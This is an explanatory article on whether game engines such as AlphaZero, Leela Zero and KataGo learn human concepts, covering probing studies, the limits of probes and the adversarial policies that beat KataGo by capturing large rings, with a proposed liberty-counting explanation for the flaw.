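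To test whether the engine could use each concept, they built 100 boards per concept on which the engine wins if it makes the reply the concept calls for and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the engine could use all seven positive concepts to win. It did worse on the negative ones, and in about a quarter of those tests it still played moves that could not affect the game.

Such moves don't affect whether the engine wins, though they look like a gap in its understanding. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly. In 49 of 100 continuations from one won position, it took more moves than it needed. Human players regard filling a dead cell as a mistake, but training gave the engine no reason to avoid it once the game was won. In this case, the engine learned a human concept well only where errors lose games, as one would expect if training removes only the errors it penalises.

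Performance on the playing tests improved before the probe scores did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a pattern first, and the network learns it later by learning to predict the search's choices. They did not test whether failing to encode a pattern on a particular board causes the network to choose a wrong move there.

They also found that the engine had learned, from play alone, a more basic concept than any in the strategy guides: the layout of the board. The engine's network is not convolutional, so its design doesn't specify which cells touch. In its first layer, each cell has its own list of weights, and the lists of neighbouring cells became more alike over training. Three quarters of the way through, the cells with the most similar lists were nearly always neighbours, though this pattern later weakened slightly along the edges. It is hard to imagine any strong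 Hex player without this concept.

### Terms and ladders in Go networks

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used words from human teachers' comments as labels for Go positions. They collected about 10,000 amateur games that stronger volunteers had reviewed move by move, with 458,182 comments on the games played on full-sized boards. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained a probe to predict from the position whether the reviewer's comment used that term, with 60 ordinary words as a control. They trained a second set of probes to detect four patterns that a program could find by rule: eyes, cuts, ladders, and walls of four or more stones in a row.

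The study compared a network that had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, which learned from self-play. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random position with the label above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| "Pincer" (a way of attacking a stone near a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
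| "Ko" (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "Atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "Eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "Alive" | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| "Life" | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| All 30 terms, on average | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| The four patterns found by rule, on average | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Words that are easy to predict from one network tend to be easy to predict from the other, with a correlation of 0.97. This is evidence of convergence, because only one network learned from other players' moves. ELF OpenGo did slightly better on "atari" and "eye" even though only the imitation network received liberty information in its input, so ELF OpenGo must have extracted something about captures from the stones alone.

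The figures are weaker evidence about live groups. "Alive" scores low, but the labels are poor because reviewers seldom mention that a group is alive when it is obvious. High scores can also be misleading. The control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, above nearly all the Go terms, presumably because reviewers tend to use it in certain kinds of position. Labelling eyes by rule avoids the noise of language, but the rule counts any empty area enclosed by stones of one colour, so it does not separate real eyes from false ones.

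Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns for both networks. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) used a method that tests causation as well as correlation to examine how Leela Zero handles them. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of an earlier DeepMind program. Its input contains only recent stone positions and whose turn it is, so any knowledge of ladders must come from training.

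A ladder fails if the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in its path. Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a breaker. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent (averaged on a logarithmic scale) without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

To find the source of the difference, Du ran the network on a board without a breaker and overwrote some of its activations with those from the matching board that had one. If the overwritten numbers contain the network's evaluation of the ladder, the probability should fall as though the breaker were there. The network stores its activations in channels, each with one number per point of the board. Overwriting one of the 256 channels, in the first five layers only, produced 79.9 per cent of the full change, compared with 15.7 per cent for the next most influential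 channel. So 1,805 numbers contain most of the evaluation, and they form almost as early as possible, because information can travel only two points per layer.

This is better evidence than a high probe score, because it shows that the network uses the information to choose its move. But it also shows a difference from the human concept, which applies to ladders in every direction. Du found that Leela Zero uses separate mechanisms for the four diagonal directions, though it handles them about equally well. Du traced only one of these mechanisms. The four match in ordinary play because training corrected each one, and nothing in the design would keep them matched in positions that training left out. The test boards also used only the simplest breaker, a single stone, while real games contain far more complicated ones.

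In a comment under the post, KataGo's creator David Wu raises the separate concern that researchers may be probing for the wrong version of a concept. Expert players care less about literal liberties than about "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a chain. Suppose a chain has two liberties, but one is an eye and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first making a connecting move elsewhere. Capturing the chain then takes three moves. Wu expects networks to track something closer to this number, which also varies with what each side is trying to achieve. A probe for literal liberties could therefore fail on a network that tracks a more useful count. He recommends studying eyes first, because a player only needs to count them up to two.

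### Ideas that people did not already have

These studies look for concepts that people already have, so they can't find any that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for new ones. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each, they compared the continuation that the stronger search settled on with continuations it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights *v* that gives the chosen line at least as high a total as the rejected ones at every step *t*:

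$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations along a chosen and a rejected line. Many sets of weights can satisfy this, so the method uses the set with the smallest total size, which tends to involve few activations. The result works like a probe for an unnamed concept.

Most candidates found this way are useless or already familiar, so all of them went through two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for the concept was trained on example positions, then tested on whether it could find AlphaZero's moves in new ones. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than activations from human games could. It removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

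Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2,700, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted a new set on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. These gains are weak evidence about how much they learned. Each set had only 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. The two sets may also have differed in difficulty, and no comparison group attempted both without seeing the solutions.

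One of the puzzles shows what these concepts are like. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to provoke a pawn move that slightly weakened Black's king, and then brought it back to the natural square. The weakness matters because in one important line White gives up the queen and continues developing, which works only if Black's pawn has moved. The grandmaster called the idea clever. Every part of the plan is familiar to chess players. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs mostly in its judgement of when each idea applies, since it never learned the rules of thumb that steer people away from some moves.

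This modestly supports the human-compatibility claim, because experts could follow some of what AlphaZero had learned on its own. But the method could find only ideas that a weighted sum can express and that a student can learn from examples, so it would have discarded any concept too alien to teach.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, look for concepts without examining the network's internals. They have language models write short programs, each of which checks a position for one pattern, or motif. Their method, BinProp, keeps the motifs that appear more often in positions an engine rates as winning than in positions it rates as losing. For Go, they used KataGo's ratings. Some of the resulting Go motifs involve liberties, including one that compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties left. This fits the earlier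 point that low counts matter most, but it is not independent evidence of convergence, because the language models that wrote the motifs were presumably trained on a lot of human writing about Go.

Press and Golubev's scoring method is more relevant here than the motifs. They start from a position with a good move and a weaker alternative, and let the engine play on from both. A motif should be true after the good move and false after the weaker one. This test alone is too easy, because in one chess example "Black has a pawn on d6" passes it but explains nothing. They therefore add *nearby negatives*, in which play begins with the good move but a later mistake loses the advantage. These positions look much like the good ones, and Black still has a pawn on d6, so the motif fails. A motif's final score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

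Under this rule, Anthropic's language model Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent on chess when asked for motifs directly and 29.6 per cent with BinProp. On Go, the averages were 15.9 and 31.4 per cent. Many of the direct answers fitted every example the model had seen but failed on every nearby negative.

### Why a probe cannot rule out a stand-in

A probe can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a network has a stand-in for "live group" that is right about every group except large rings, which it always gets wrong. If one test position in a thousand involves a large ring, a probe that reads the stand-in perfectly will be 99.9 per cent accurate.

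Now take a second network that has the real concept, with a probe that misreads one position in a thousand at random. On 30,000 positions, the size of the test sets in the AlphaZero study, the expected results are:

| Test positions | Number | Errors, stand-in | Errors, real concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups | 29,970 | 0 | about 30 |
| Large rings | 30 | 30 | about 0 |
| All | 30,000 | 30 | about 30 |

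Both probes score 99.9 per cent, even though the first network misjudges every ring and the second misjudges none. The controls don't distinguish the two networks either, because the stand-in takes nearly as much work to compute as the concept. It would therefore be just as hard to read from the raw input, and a probe for it would do just as badly on random labels or shuffled boards.

Real probes are usually much less accurate than this, which makes the problem even harder to see. A probe that is right 95 per cent of the time makes about 1,500 errors on 30,000 positions, and chance typically shifts that number by nearly 40 from one test set to the next. Thirty misjudged rings would be hard to detect against that variation. In ordinary games, rings probably also appear in fewer than one in a thousand positions.

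McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's results cannot show whether it has found a concept or something correlated with it. Testing on new positions shows only that the two still go together in positions of the same kind. The usual remedy is to change one thing and hold everything else fixed, but chess concepts are too entangled for that. For instance, if a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

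McGrath and colleagues found that a probe's errors can cluster in one kind of position. They examined the worst predictions of the probe for Stockfish's total score, the top 0.05 per cent by size of error. In 12 of these the probe rated White's position too highly, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. This happens because Stockfish automatically searches further when an exchange is under way, so its scoring formula can ignore the half-finished trade, while AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The network was therefore not necessarily wrong, and the fault may lie in using Stockfish's formula as the label. The probe's overall score did not reveal the pattern, which McGrath and colleagues found only by looking at individual positions.

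This kind of inspection would reveal a blind spot for rings only if the test positions included rings, and the chess and Go probes both used positions from human games. The stronger methods, the Hex playing tests and Du's overwriting experiment, show how an engine uses its information, but they too are limited to the kinds of board that the researchers thought to build. An engine with the stand-in would pass any number of life-and-death tests on groups that don't form rings.

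Once a researcher suspects that rings are an exception, it is easy to check. A few dozen positions would be enough, arranged in pairs that differ by a stone or two, so that the ring lives in one and dies in the other. The researcher could compare the network's activations on these positions, as later work on cyclic positions did, or simply read the engine's evaluations. It is harder to know which exception to test for, because a concept like "live group" could fail in a huge number of ways and a probe's average score doesn't show which.

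## How an adversary tests a concept, and the exploit it found

Researchers can train a program to look for where a concept fails, rather than guess. The engine they want to test is the *victim*, and the program they train only to beat it is the *adversary*. An adversary that plays Go poorly can beat a superhuman victim only by creating positions that the victim badly misjudges, so training it to win pushes it towards those positions.

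Suppose an engine's stand-in for "live group" is wrong only about large rings, and a ring decides one ordinary game in a thousand. The engine then loses at most 0.1 per cent of its games because of the flaw, which nobody would notice. If an adversary can bring about such a ring in nine games out of ten, the engine could lose up to 90 per cent of them through the same flaw, because most games now depend on the cases where the stand-in differs from the concept.

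Self-play is a weaker test than a separate adversary because both sides, though each is trying to win, use the same network. If that network rates a surrounded ring as safe, the attacking side has no reason to go after it, so the ring survives and the games contain little evidence that the rating is wrong. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Real training has no such guarantee, though it tends to remove the exploits that are easy to find.

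Adversaries miss some errors too. Training rewards them for winning, so it doesn't steer them toward errors that don't make the engine lose, such as the Hex engine's wasted moves in dead cells. They may also converge on one exploit that works and miss others.

### Exploitability

The standard measure of an engine's worst case is its *exploitability*. Let $v(\pi,\rho)$ be the share of games that an engine with strategy π wins against an opponent with strategy ρ, when each plays Black half the time. The *best response* to π is the opposing strategy that makes this share as small as possible:

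$$b(\pi)=\arg\min_{\rho}\, v(\pi,\rho)$$

The half point in White's bonus rules out draws, so two perfect players who swap colours each win half their games. For a game like this, the general definition in Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), *Approximate Exploitability*, comes to

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\tfrac12-v\big(\pi,b(\pi)\big)$$

It is 0 for a perfect engine and ½ for an engine that some opponent can beat every time.

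Results against strong opponents don't show how exploitable a player is. In rock-paper-scissors, the perfect strategy is to choose at random, and it only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock. That player is as exploitable as possible, but the weakness only shows against an opponent who targets it.

Nobody can compute the best response in Go, because that would mean following every line of play through roughly $10^{170}$ positions. Timbers and colleagues therefore proposed the *approximate best response*: hold the engine fixed, and train a searching program to beat it. Whatever strategy *a* this program learns, the true best response does at least as well, so

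$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-v(\pi,a)$$

If an adversary wins 90 per cent of its games, the engine's exploitability is at least 0.4, but a win rate of 10 per cent proves nothing about exploitability because a better adversary might win every game.

The gap between the bound and the true value can be large. In a simplified two-player poker, the trained adversary won 99 per cent of what a best response would win from a player who acts at random, but only 69 per cent of what it would win from a player who always calls. A simpler, hand-designed method got 99 per cent from the player who always calls. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' adversary learned to beat an early training version of their AlphaZero copy but not later versions. They suspect it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. An attack may therefore fail because the adversary had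 trouble learning, even if the engine has exploitable weaknesses.

We would learn little about a Go engine even from its exact exploitability. Timbers and colleagues compare a chess program that always resigns with a strong one that loses to one very clever line. Both are maximally exploitable, though the second is the better player. They suggest looking at how hard an exploit is to find, for example how much training it takes. In a dispute about concepts, what the exploit consists of also matters.

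### Altered boards as a weaker test

Searching directly for positions that an engine plays badly is easier than playing a game to reach them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games and added one or two stones that did not change who was winning. In one example, Black can capture a large white group. After the researchers added two pointless stones far away, KataGo with 50 visits saved four of its own stones instead.

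To find such cases automatically, the researchers used a stronger setting of KataGo, with 800 visits, to judge positions. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed this stronger setting's estimate of the winning chances by at most ten percentage points. The attack succeeded if the target engine made a good move on the original board and a much worse one on the altered board. Against KataGo's network without search, two stones were enough in 92 per cent of 99 games. With 50 visits, they were enough in 68 per cent of 19 games. Three amateurs checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 per cent. They recognised every bad move by the network without search as a mistake, but only 70 per cent of those made with search.

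This shows that the engine makes simple mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about the engine's concepts. The network's input includes the last few moves, and Lan and colleagues found that many of the errors came from relying too heavily on the most recent one. When they averaged the network's output with its output for the same board after a reordered history, the success rate of their one-stone attack on the bare network fell from 84 to 58 per cent across the 19 games. An engine might judge groups well and still focus on the wrong part of the board because of the stone recorded as the opponent's latest move.

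Lan and colleagues also could not steer an engine into these positions during a game, as they acknowledge. Wang and colleagues add that the altered history makes it look as if the engine itself had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who can place the engine's stones has easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Wang and colleagues' own adversary can only place a stone of its own colour or pass, as any player may.

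### How the adversary learns

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained a new network, starting from random weights, on games against it. This adversary had six blocks of layers to KataGo's forty and needed about a fiftieth of the computation per position. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy can, but the attack did not use its weights directly.

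The adversary learned only from its own turns. In self-play, a network learns to imitate the moves of both sides because it plays both, but imitating the victim would have taught the adversary to play like KataGo.

The search also had to change. When an ordinary engine reads ahead, it uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. Suppose White has a plan that captures a ring unless Black defends at one point. If White's network would find the defence, a normal search predicts that Black will too and rejects the plan. But if Black is a victim whose policy gives the defending move a probability of 2 per cent, the plan works 98 times out of 100. Wang and colleagues' search therefore samples the opponent's replies from the victim's policy and uses KataGo's usual rule only for the adversary's own moves.

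This method treats the victim as if it played without search, so it underestimates a victim that reads ahead. A second version runs a full search for the victim at each imagined reply, which is more accurate but takes much more computation. To choose one move, an adversary that examines 600 positions against a victim with 4,096 visits would need around 2.5 million evaluations. Most of the experiments used the first version.

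An adversary that starts as a random network loses every game to KataGo, so it has no wins to learn from. Like KataGo, the adversary trained to predict who would own each point, which let it learn even from defeats. It also faced increasingly strong opponents, taken from the checkpoints, or saved versions, that KataGo's developers publish from the whole of its training. It began with a weak early checkpoint and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network without search, Wang and colleagues raised the number of visits in steps, eventually to 131,072, and required a 75 per cent win rate before each increase.

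A program could also beat KataGo by being better at Go, which would not be evidence of a blind spot. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a failure of transitivity: the adversary beats the engine, the engine beats strong humans, and weak humans beat the adversary. Tony Wang, a novice at the game, beat the adversary behind their main result by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The same adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. As the team acknowledges on its web page *Human games*, the adversary predicted its human opponent's moves as if he were KataGo without search. It might have done better with an accurate model of him, but hardly well enough for general skill to explain its results against KataGo.

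### What four hypotheses predict

Finding an exploit doesn't by itself show what is wrong with the engine. Four explanations make different predictions about how the exploit should behave.

| What the engine has | Can people describe the exploit? | Does removing one feature end it? | Does it transfer to other engines? | Does it survive retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact concept | There is no exploit based on misjudged groups | – | – | – |
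| An approximation with a blind spot | Yes, as a class of positions | Yes, if that feature defines the class | Probably, where engines learned a similar approximation | Probably, in new variants, until the engine learns the concept |
| An engine-specific error | Perhaps, as a setting or a sequence of moves | Perhaps, but the feature may have nothing to do with the concept | No | No, once training corrects the error |
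| Scattered weaknesses with no pattern | No, because the wins have little in common | No, because different wins depend on different features | Not as a single method | Yes, but as a new and unrelated exploit each time |

An engine with the exact concept of a live group could still lose, for instance because it had learned the wrong scoring rules. It should not lose by mistaking a doomed group for a safe one, unless the group's status is too hard for its search to work out. That exception matters little if a beginner can work out the status.

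Removing a feature means making the smallest change to the position that breaks the ring without changing which groups live or die. An approximation that fails on rings should then give the right answer. If the engine's errors have no pattern, breaking the ring should help no more often than any other small change.

The last column requires an *adaptive attack*, which researchers retrain against the improved engine. If the old attack stops working, the engine may have learned the concept or only the positions that attack produced. The new attack's win rate and the kind of exploit it finds both matter, because some attack should still succeed whether the engine has a blind spot or scattered weaknesses.

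These explanations can overlap. An approximation might have a blind spot found in only one network, and an engine can have one well-defined weakness alongside many small ones.

### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited the rules for ending a game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, an early version of the work, described only this attack. The adversary takes one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. Human players would remove the scattered stones as dead. Under KataGo's automatic scoring, they stay on the board unless KataGo captures them, and the empty areas they touch count for neither side. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends with the adversary ahead.

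The attack worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, playing without search. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before passing, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it then passed and lost by about 86.

Lan and colleagues object that this is not a realistic defeat, since people normally remove dead stones before counting the score. Wang and colleagues reply that they tested KataGo under rules it had trained with at least as often as any others, that the network receives the rules as part of its input, and that they had switched off the options for human-style play. They are right that KataGo lost under its own rules. But the attack is little evidence about liberties or live groups, because KataGo had dominated the board by any human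 standard, and its error was about what it still had to do before the game could end.

Timbers and colleagues' adversary had found a closely related flaw in a separately trained AlphaZero, which, like KataGo, passed in positions it wrongly rated as won under automatic scoring. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90 per cent of games against AlphaZero's network without search and 65 per cent when AlphaZero had 800 visits. KataGo needed much less search to resist the pass attack, whose best win rate fell from 88 per cent at 8 visits to 8 per cent at 16. The attack stopped working at 32 visits.

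Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by hard-coding a rule into KataGo. The patched engine may pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory that is safe by a version of Benson's condition, a strict test of whether stones stay alive even if their owner never replies. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch had little effect on ordinary strength, since the patched engine won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one when both used 2,048 visits.

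But the patch created a new weakness. In a seki, where whoever moves first loses stones, the right move may be to pass. The patched engine could not pass, and another adversary learned to set up such positions and wait. The unpatched engine handled them correctly. This error is clearly engine-specific, because it depends on one line of added code and disappears when that line is removed.

### The cyclic attack, in one game

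Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched engine. This adversary learned the cyclic attack, in which it wins by capturing a large ring. A game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits shows how the attack usually goes.

The adversary, playing White, opens so poorly that KataGo, playing Black, estimates its own winning chances at above 90 per cent before move 10. A strong human player would also be happy with Black's position. At move 20 White begins a small square group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines, close to the edge, and Black takes control of the centre.

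At move 74, White starts to use the apparently dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounds the black stones that surround them. Black's group in the upper left now forms a closed loop, with white stones inside and outside it. Black is strong in the area and often plays elsewhere, which may be why the adversary builds the trap there.

Until White plays move 189, Black can save the ring with a straightforward move and win by a huge margin. The expert who analysed the game thought that even someone who had played for a few months might find it. Black plays elsewhere, White closes the last way out, and the ring can't be saved. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no chance of making up the loss.

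KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more slowly. In some games KataGo's estimate swings wildly before settling on a loss. In one game it jumped up and down over about 25 moves during a *ko*, a fight in which the players repeatedly recapture the same point.

The games that KataGo won do not show that it recognised the danger. In all ten that the expert examined, the adversary had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but played the wrong move. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. It might have made those moves because the ring was in danger, but a player with a big lead makes such tidying-up moves anyway.

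### How often it wins, and at what cost

The adversary examined 600 positions per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | unpatched | 50 | 82% |
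| 10,000,000 | unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The unpatched engine loses about as often as the patched one, so the patch is not the cause. The last row is the least precise because it covers only fifty games, so the true rate could be anywhere from just under 60 to just over 80 per cent. KataGo also had to run 1,024 searches in parallel to finish those games, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. Even so, ten million visits is far more than anyone normally uses, and takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

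These win rates are only a lower bound on exploitability, and they understate the weakness because some of the adversary's losses came from its own mistakes. It lost nine of 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but in five of those nine it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. Wang and colleagues replayed these five positions with the more compute-intensive search, which models the victim's search as well as its network's raw move choices. The adversary then found the right move every time, provided it simulated enough of the victim's search.

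Extra search helps KataGo, but not reliably. The researchers collected ten positions from games against an earlier version of the adversary, each taken from the last point at which KataGo could still win. With the 1,600 visits it had used in the games, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in five of them with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. The fully trained adversary made its decisive move earlier, an average of 8.4 moves before the capture in a sample of 25 games, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. In five positions from its wins against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still failed with a billion. If the network misjudges the ring until the stones are captured, search has to reach the capture to correct the error, and two extra moves can put it out of reach.

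Training the cyclic adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train the victim. By Timbers and colleagues' criterion, the weakness is fairly well hidden, since finding it took more than a hundred times as much computation as the pass attack. That 14 per cent is an upper limit on the difficulty, because a version saved at 7.6 per cent already won 94 per cent of games against the patched engine with 4,096 visits. Most of the computation went into KataGo's own search during the training games. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total.

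Odd play alone doesn't explain the results. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple programs that played deliberately odd moves, such as placing random stones around the edge or mirroring KataGo's moves. The edge program won 45 per cent of its games as White against the unpatched engine without search. None of the programs worked well against KataGo with four visits, or against the patched engine even without search. Board size also ties the cyclic adversary's wins to rings, because it wins only on boards of 12×12 and larger, the only sizes on which it builds them.

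The expert also examined games from successive stages of the adversary's training, and saw that it had found other weaknesses before rings. Early on, it beat a weak KataGo checkpoint that played without search. The expert could not describe its method, but that checkpoint seemed to have trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position. Later the adversary learned to surround large groups that were short of liberties, with many single stones nearby that KataGo could capture. KataGo would sometimes fill one of such a group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and then lose both groups. Most of these groups were not rings. This method beat the strongest network when it played without search, but won almost no games against 4,096 visits of search. The adversary then moved to rings, but it did not build traps deep enough to beat a victim that searched until towards the end of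 training.

Without search, KataGo's network has several weaknesses in judging whether it can lose a large group, and some of them have no obvious pattern. Search corrects most of them. The ring is the weakness that remained as the adversary faced stronger and stronger search, so it is the best candidate for a systematic error, though the network makes other mistakes about liberties too.

### A human repeats it

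Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, played the attack without a computer's help. On the KGS server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. It was the strongest program available on the server at the time. Pelrine then gave it three, five and nine free stones and won each time. Pelrine also beat KataGo with 100,000 visits, as well as Leela Zero, a separately trained engine.

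In Pelrine's plan, the human first builds a small group and gets the engine to surround it, which creates the ring. The human then surrounds the ring from outside and removes its last way to live before the engine defends. Meanwhile, the human has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In the game against KataGo with 100,000 visits, the inner group was in place by move 36. Pelrine arranged the position so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move at move 95, so its mistake came later, when it failed to save the ring after Pelrine had surrounded it at move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's surrounding stones had so many gaps at move 141 that KataGo could easily have made its group live or captured some of those stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227.

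KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before the adversary found it. A person could then explain it in a few sentences and use it from different openings, with stones in different places. That rules out an error tied to one exact sequence of moves, and it is hard to reconcile with scattered weaknesses that have no pattern. It fits an approximation with a blind spot. It would also fit an error confined to KataGo's network. The win against Leela Zero is evidence against that, but weak evidence, because it comes from one human's games against one other engine.

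## What the engine may be computing when it misjudges a ring

The most detailed proposal for why KataGo misjudges rings comes from its developer, David Wu, in the 2023 discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggests that the network counts a chain's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This method would give the right answer for most shapes, but on a large loop the totals would travel all the way around and include the same liberties again.

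### Two ways to count

Wu compares a convolutional network to the game of telephone because each layer passes information only from a point to its neighbours. So information about the far end of a long chain has to pass through dozens of layers.

If a stone in the middle of a horizontal row receives a total of three liberties from the stones on its right and has one empty point above it, a total of four goes on to the left. A second total travels from left to right. Adding both incoming totals to the stone's own liberties gives the count for the whole row, and each layer needs to combine information only from a stone and its neighbours.

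To compare this with the exact count, let $E(s)$ be the set of empty points next to stone *s*. The exact number of liberties of a chain *C* is the size of all these sets merged into one:

$$\text{liberties}(C)=\Big|\bigcup_{s\in C}E(s)\Big|$$

Merging removes repeats, and the running count has no such step. Let $N(s)$ be the stones of the same colour next to *s*, and let $\ell(s)$ be the number of empty points next to *s*, reduced where a nearby stone has already counted the same point. The total that goes from stone *s* to its neighbour *t* in step *k* + 1 is

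$$m^{(k+1)}_{s\to t}=\ell(s)+\sum_{u\in N(s),\,u\neq t}m^{(k)}_{u\to s}$$

with all totals starting at zero. The condition $u\neq t$ stops a total from going straight back to the stone it came from. The count at stone *s* after *k* steps is

$$\text{count}^{(k)}(s)=\ell(s)+\sum_{u\in N(s)}m^{(k)}_{u\to s}$$

If the chain is shaped like a tree, with branches but no loops, only one route connects any two of its stones. Each stone's liberties therefore reach *s* exactly once, and the two counts agree after enough steps. In a loop, at least two routes connect any two stones, and a total doesn't record which stones its liberties came from, so the same liberties can be counted more than once.

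Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write a program to explore a set of connected points and don't have it keep a list of the points it has visited. Without the list, the code is shorter, uses less memory and works on trees, but it fails on loops. He argues that the exact count has a more elegant definition but the running count is easier to carry out.

A running count alone would also go wrong on a solid square of four stones, which is a small loop. Wu expects the engine to handle that case, since a few layers are enough to recognise a small shape and such shapes are extremely common. His proposal is therefore a running count with learned corrections for small loops but not for large ones. He doesn't say how large a loop must be to go uncorrected.

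KataGo's few pooling blocks combine information from the whole board in one step. According to Wu's description of the network, each of these blocks then adds the same amount to a given channel at every point. This suits facts about the whole game, such as who is ahead, but it is an awkward way to store a separate liberty count for each of the many chains on a crowded board.

### A ring of sixteen stones

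The following example uses a black chain that runs around the edge of a five-by-five square, with its stones numbered clockwise:

```
 1   2   3   4   5
16               6
15               7
14               8
13  12  11  10   9
```

Suppose that the ring has five liberties, all outside it, next to stones 2, 4, 7, 11 and 14. Each touches only one stone of the ring, and White occupies every other point next to the ring. (In a real attack the ring is usually bigger, because White can't make two eyes in a three-by-three space.)

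The ring has exactly five liberties, none of which belong to stone 1. After four steps, stone 1 has received the liberties of stones 2 to 5 from one side and of stones 13 to 16 from the other, three in all. After eight steps, the totals from the two sides have met at the opposite corner, and the running count is five, which is correct. But the counting has no stopping rule. After sixteen steps, each total has gone all the way round and collected all five liberties, so stone 1 has a count of ten. After a second lap, it has twenty.

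Suppose a white stone replaces the black stone at corner 9. The other fifteen black stones still form one chain with the same five liberties, because stone 9 had none. The white stones inside are still shut in, since the new white stone touches them only diagonally. But the black chain is now an open line with two ends, and the running count settles at the right number.

| Steps in each direction | Running count at stone 1, closed ring | Running count at stone 1, broken ring |
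|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 (once around) | 10 | 5 |
| 32 (twice around) | 20 | 5 |

Stopping after eight steps would correct the count for this ring but make it wrong for other shapes. In a straight chain of sixteen stones, information about the liberties at one end takes fifteen steps to reach the other. A network that passes totals long enough to count the straight chain correctly will overcount the ring. KataGo's forty blocks can move information about eighty points, enough to go five times around this small ring or twice around one with forty stones.

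Such an overcount would cause the behaviour seen in the attack. Suppose the white stones around the ring have seven liberties. If the ring has five, Black loses the capturing race even when moving first and has to save the ring another way. If it had ten, Black would be comfortably ahead and could play elsewhere, as KataGo does.

The numbers above are illustrative. Nobody has measured such values inside KataGo, and a real network could reduce the totals or stop adding beyond some size. It would still misjudge the ring as long as the total came out clearly too high.

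### Why training would leave the error in place

The second half of Wu's explanation is that large rings are too rare for training to correct the count. He estimates that less than 0.1 per cent of games have a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, he recalls a notable case only every few years, and it usually makes the Go news.

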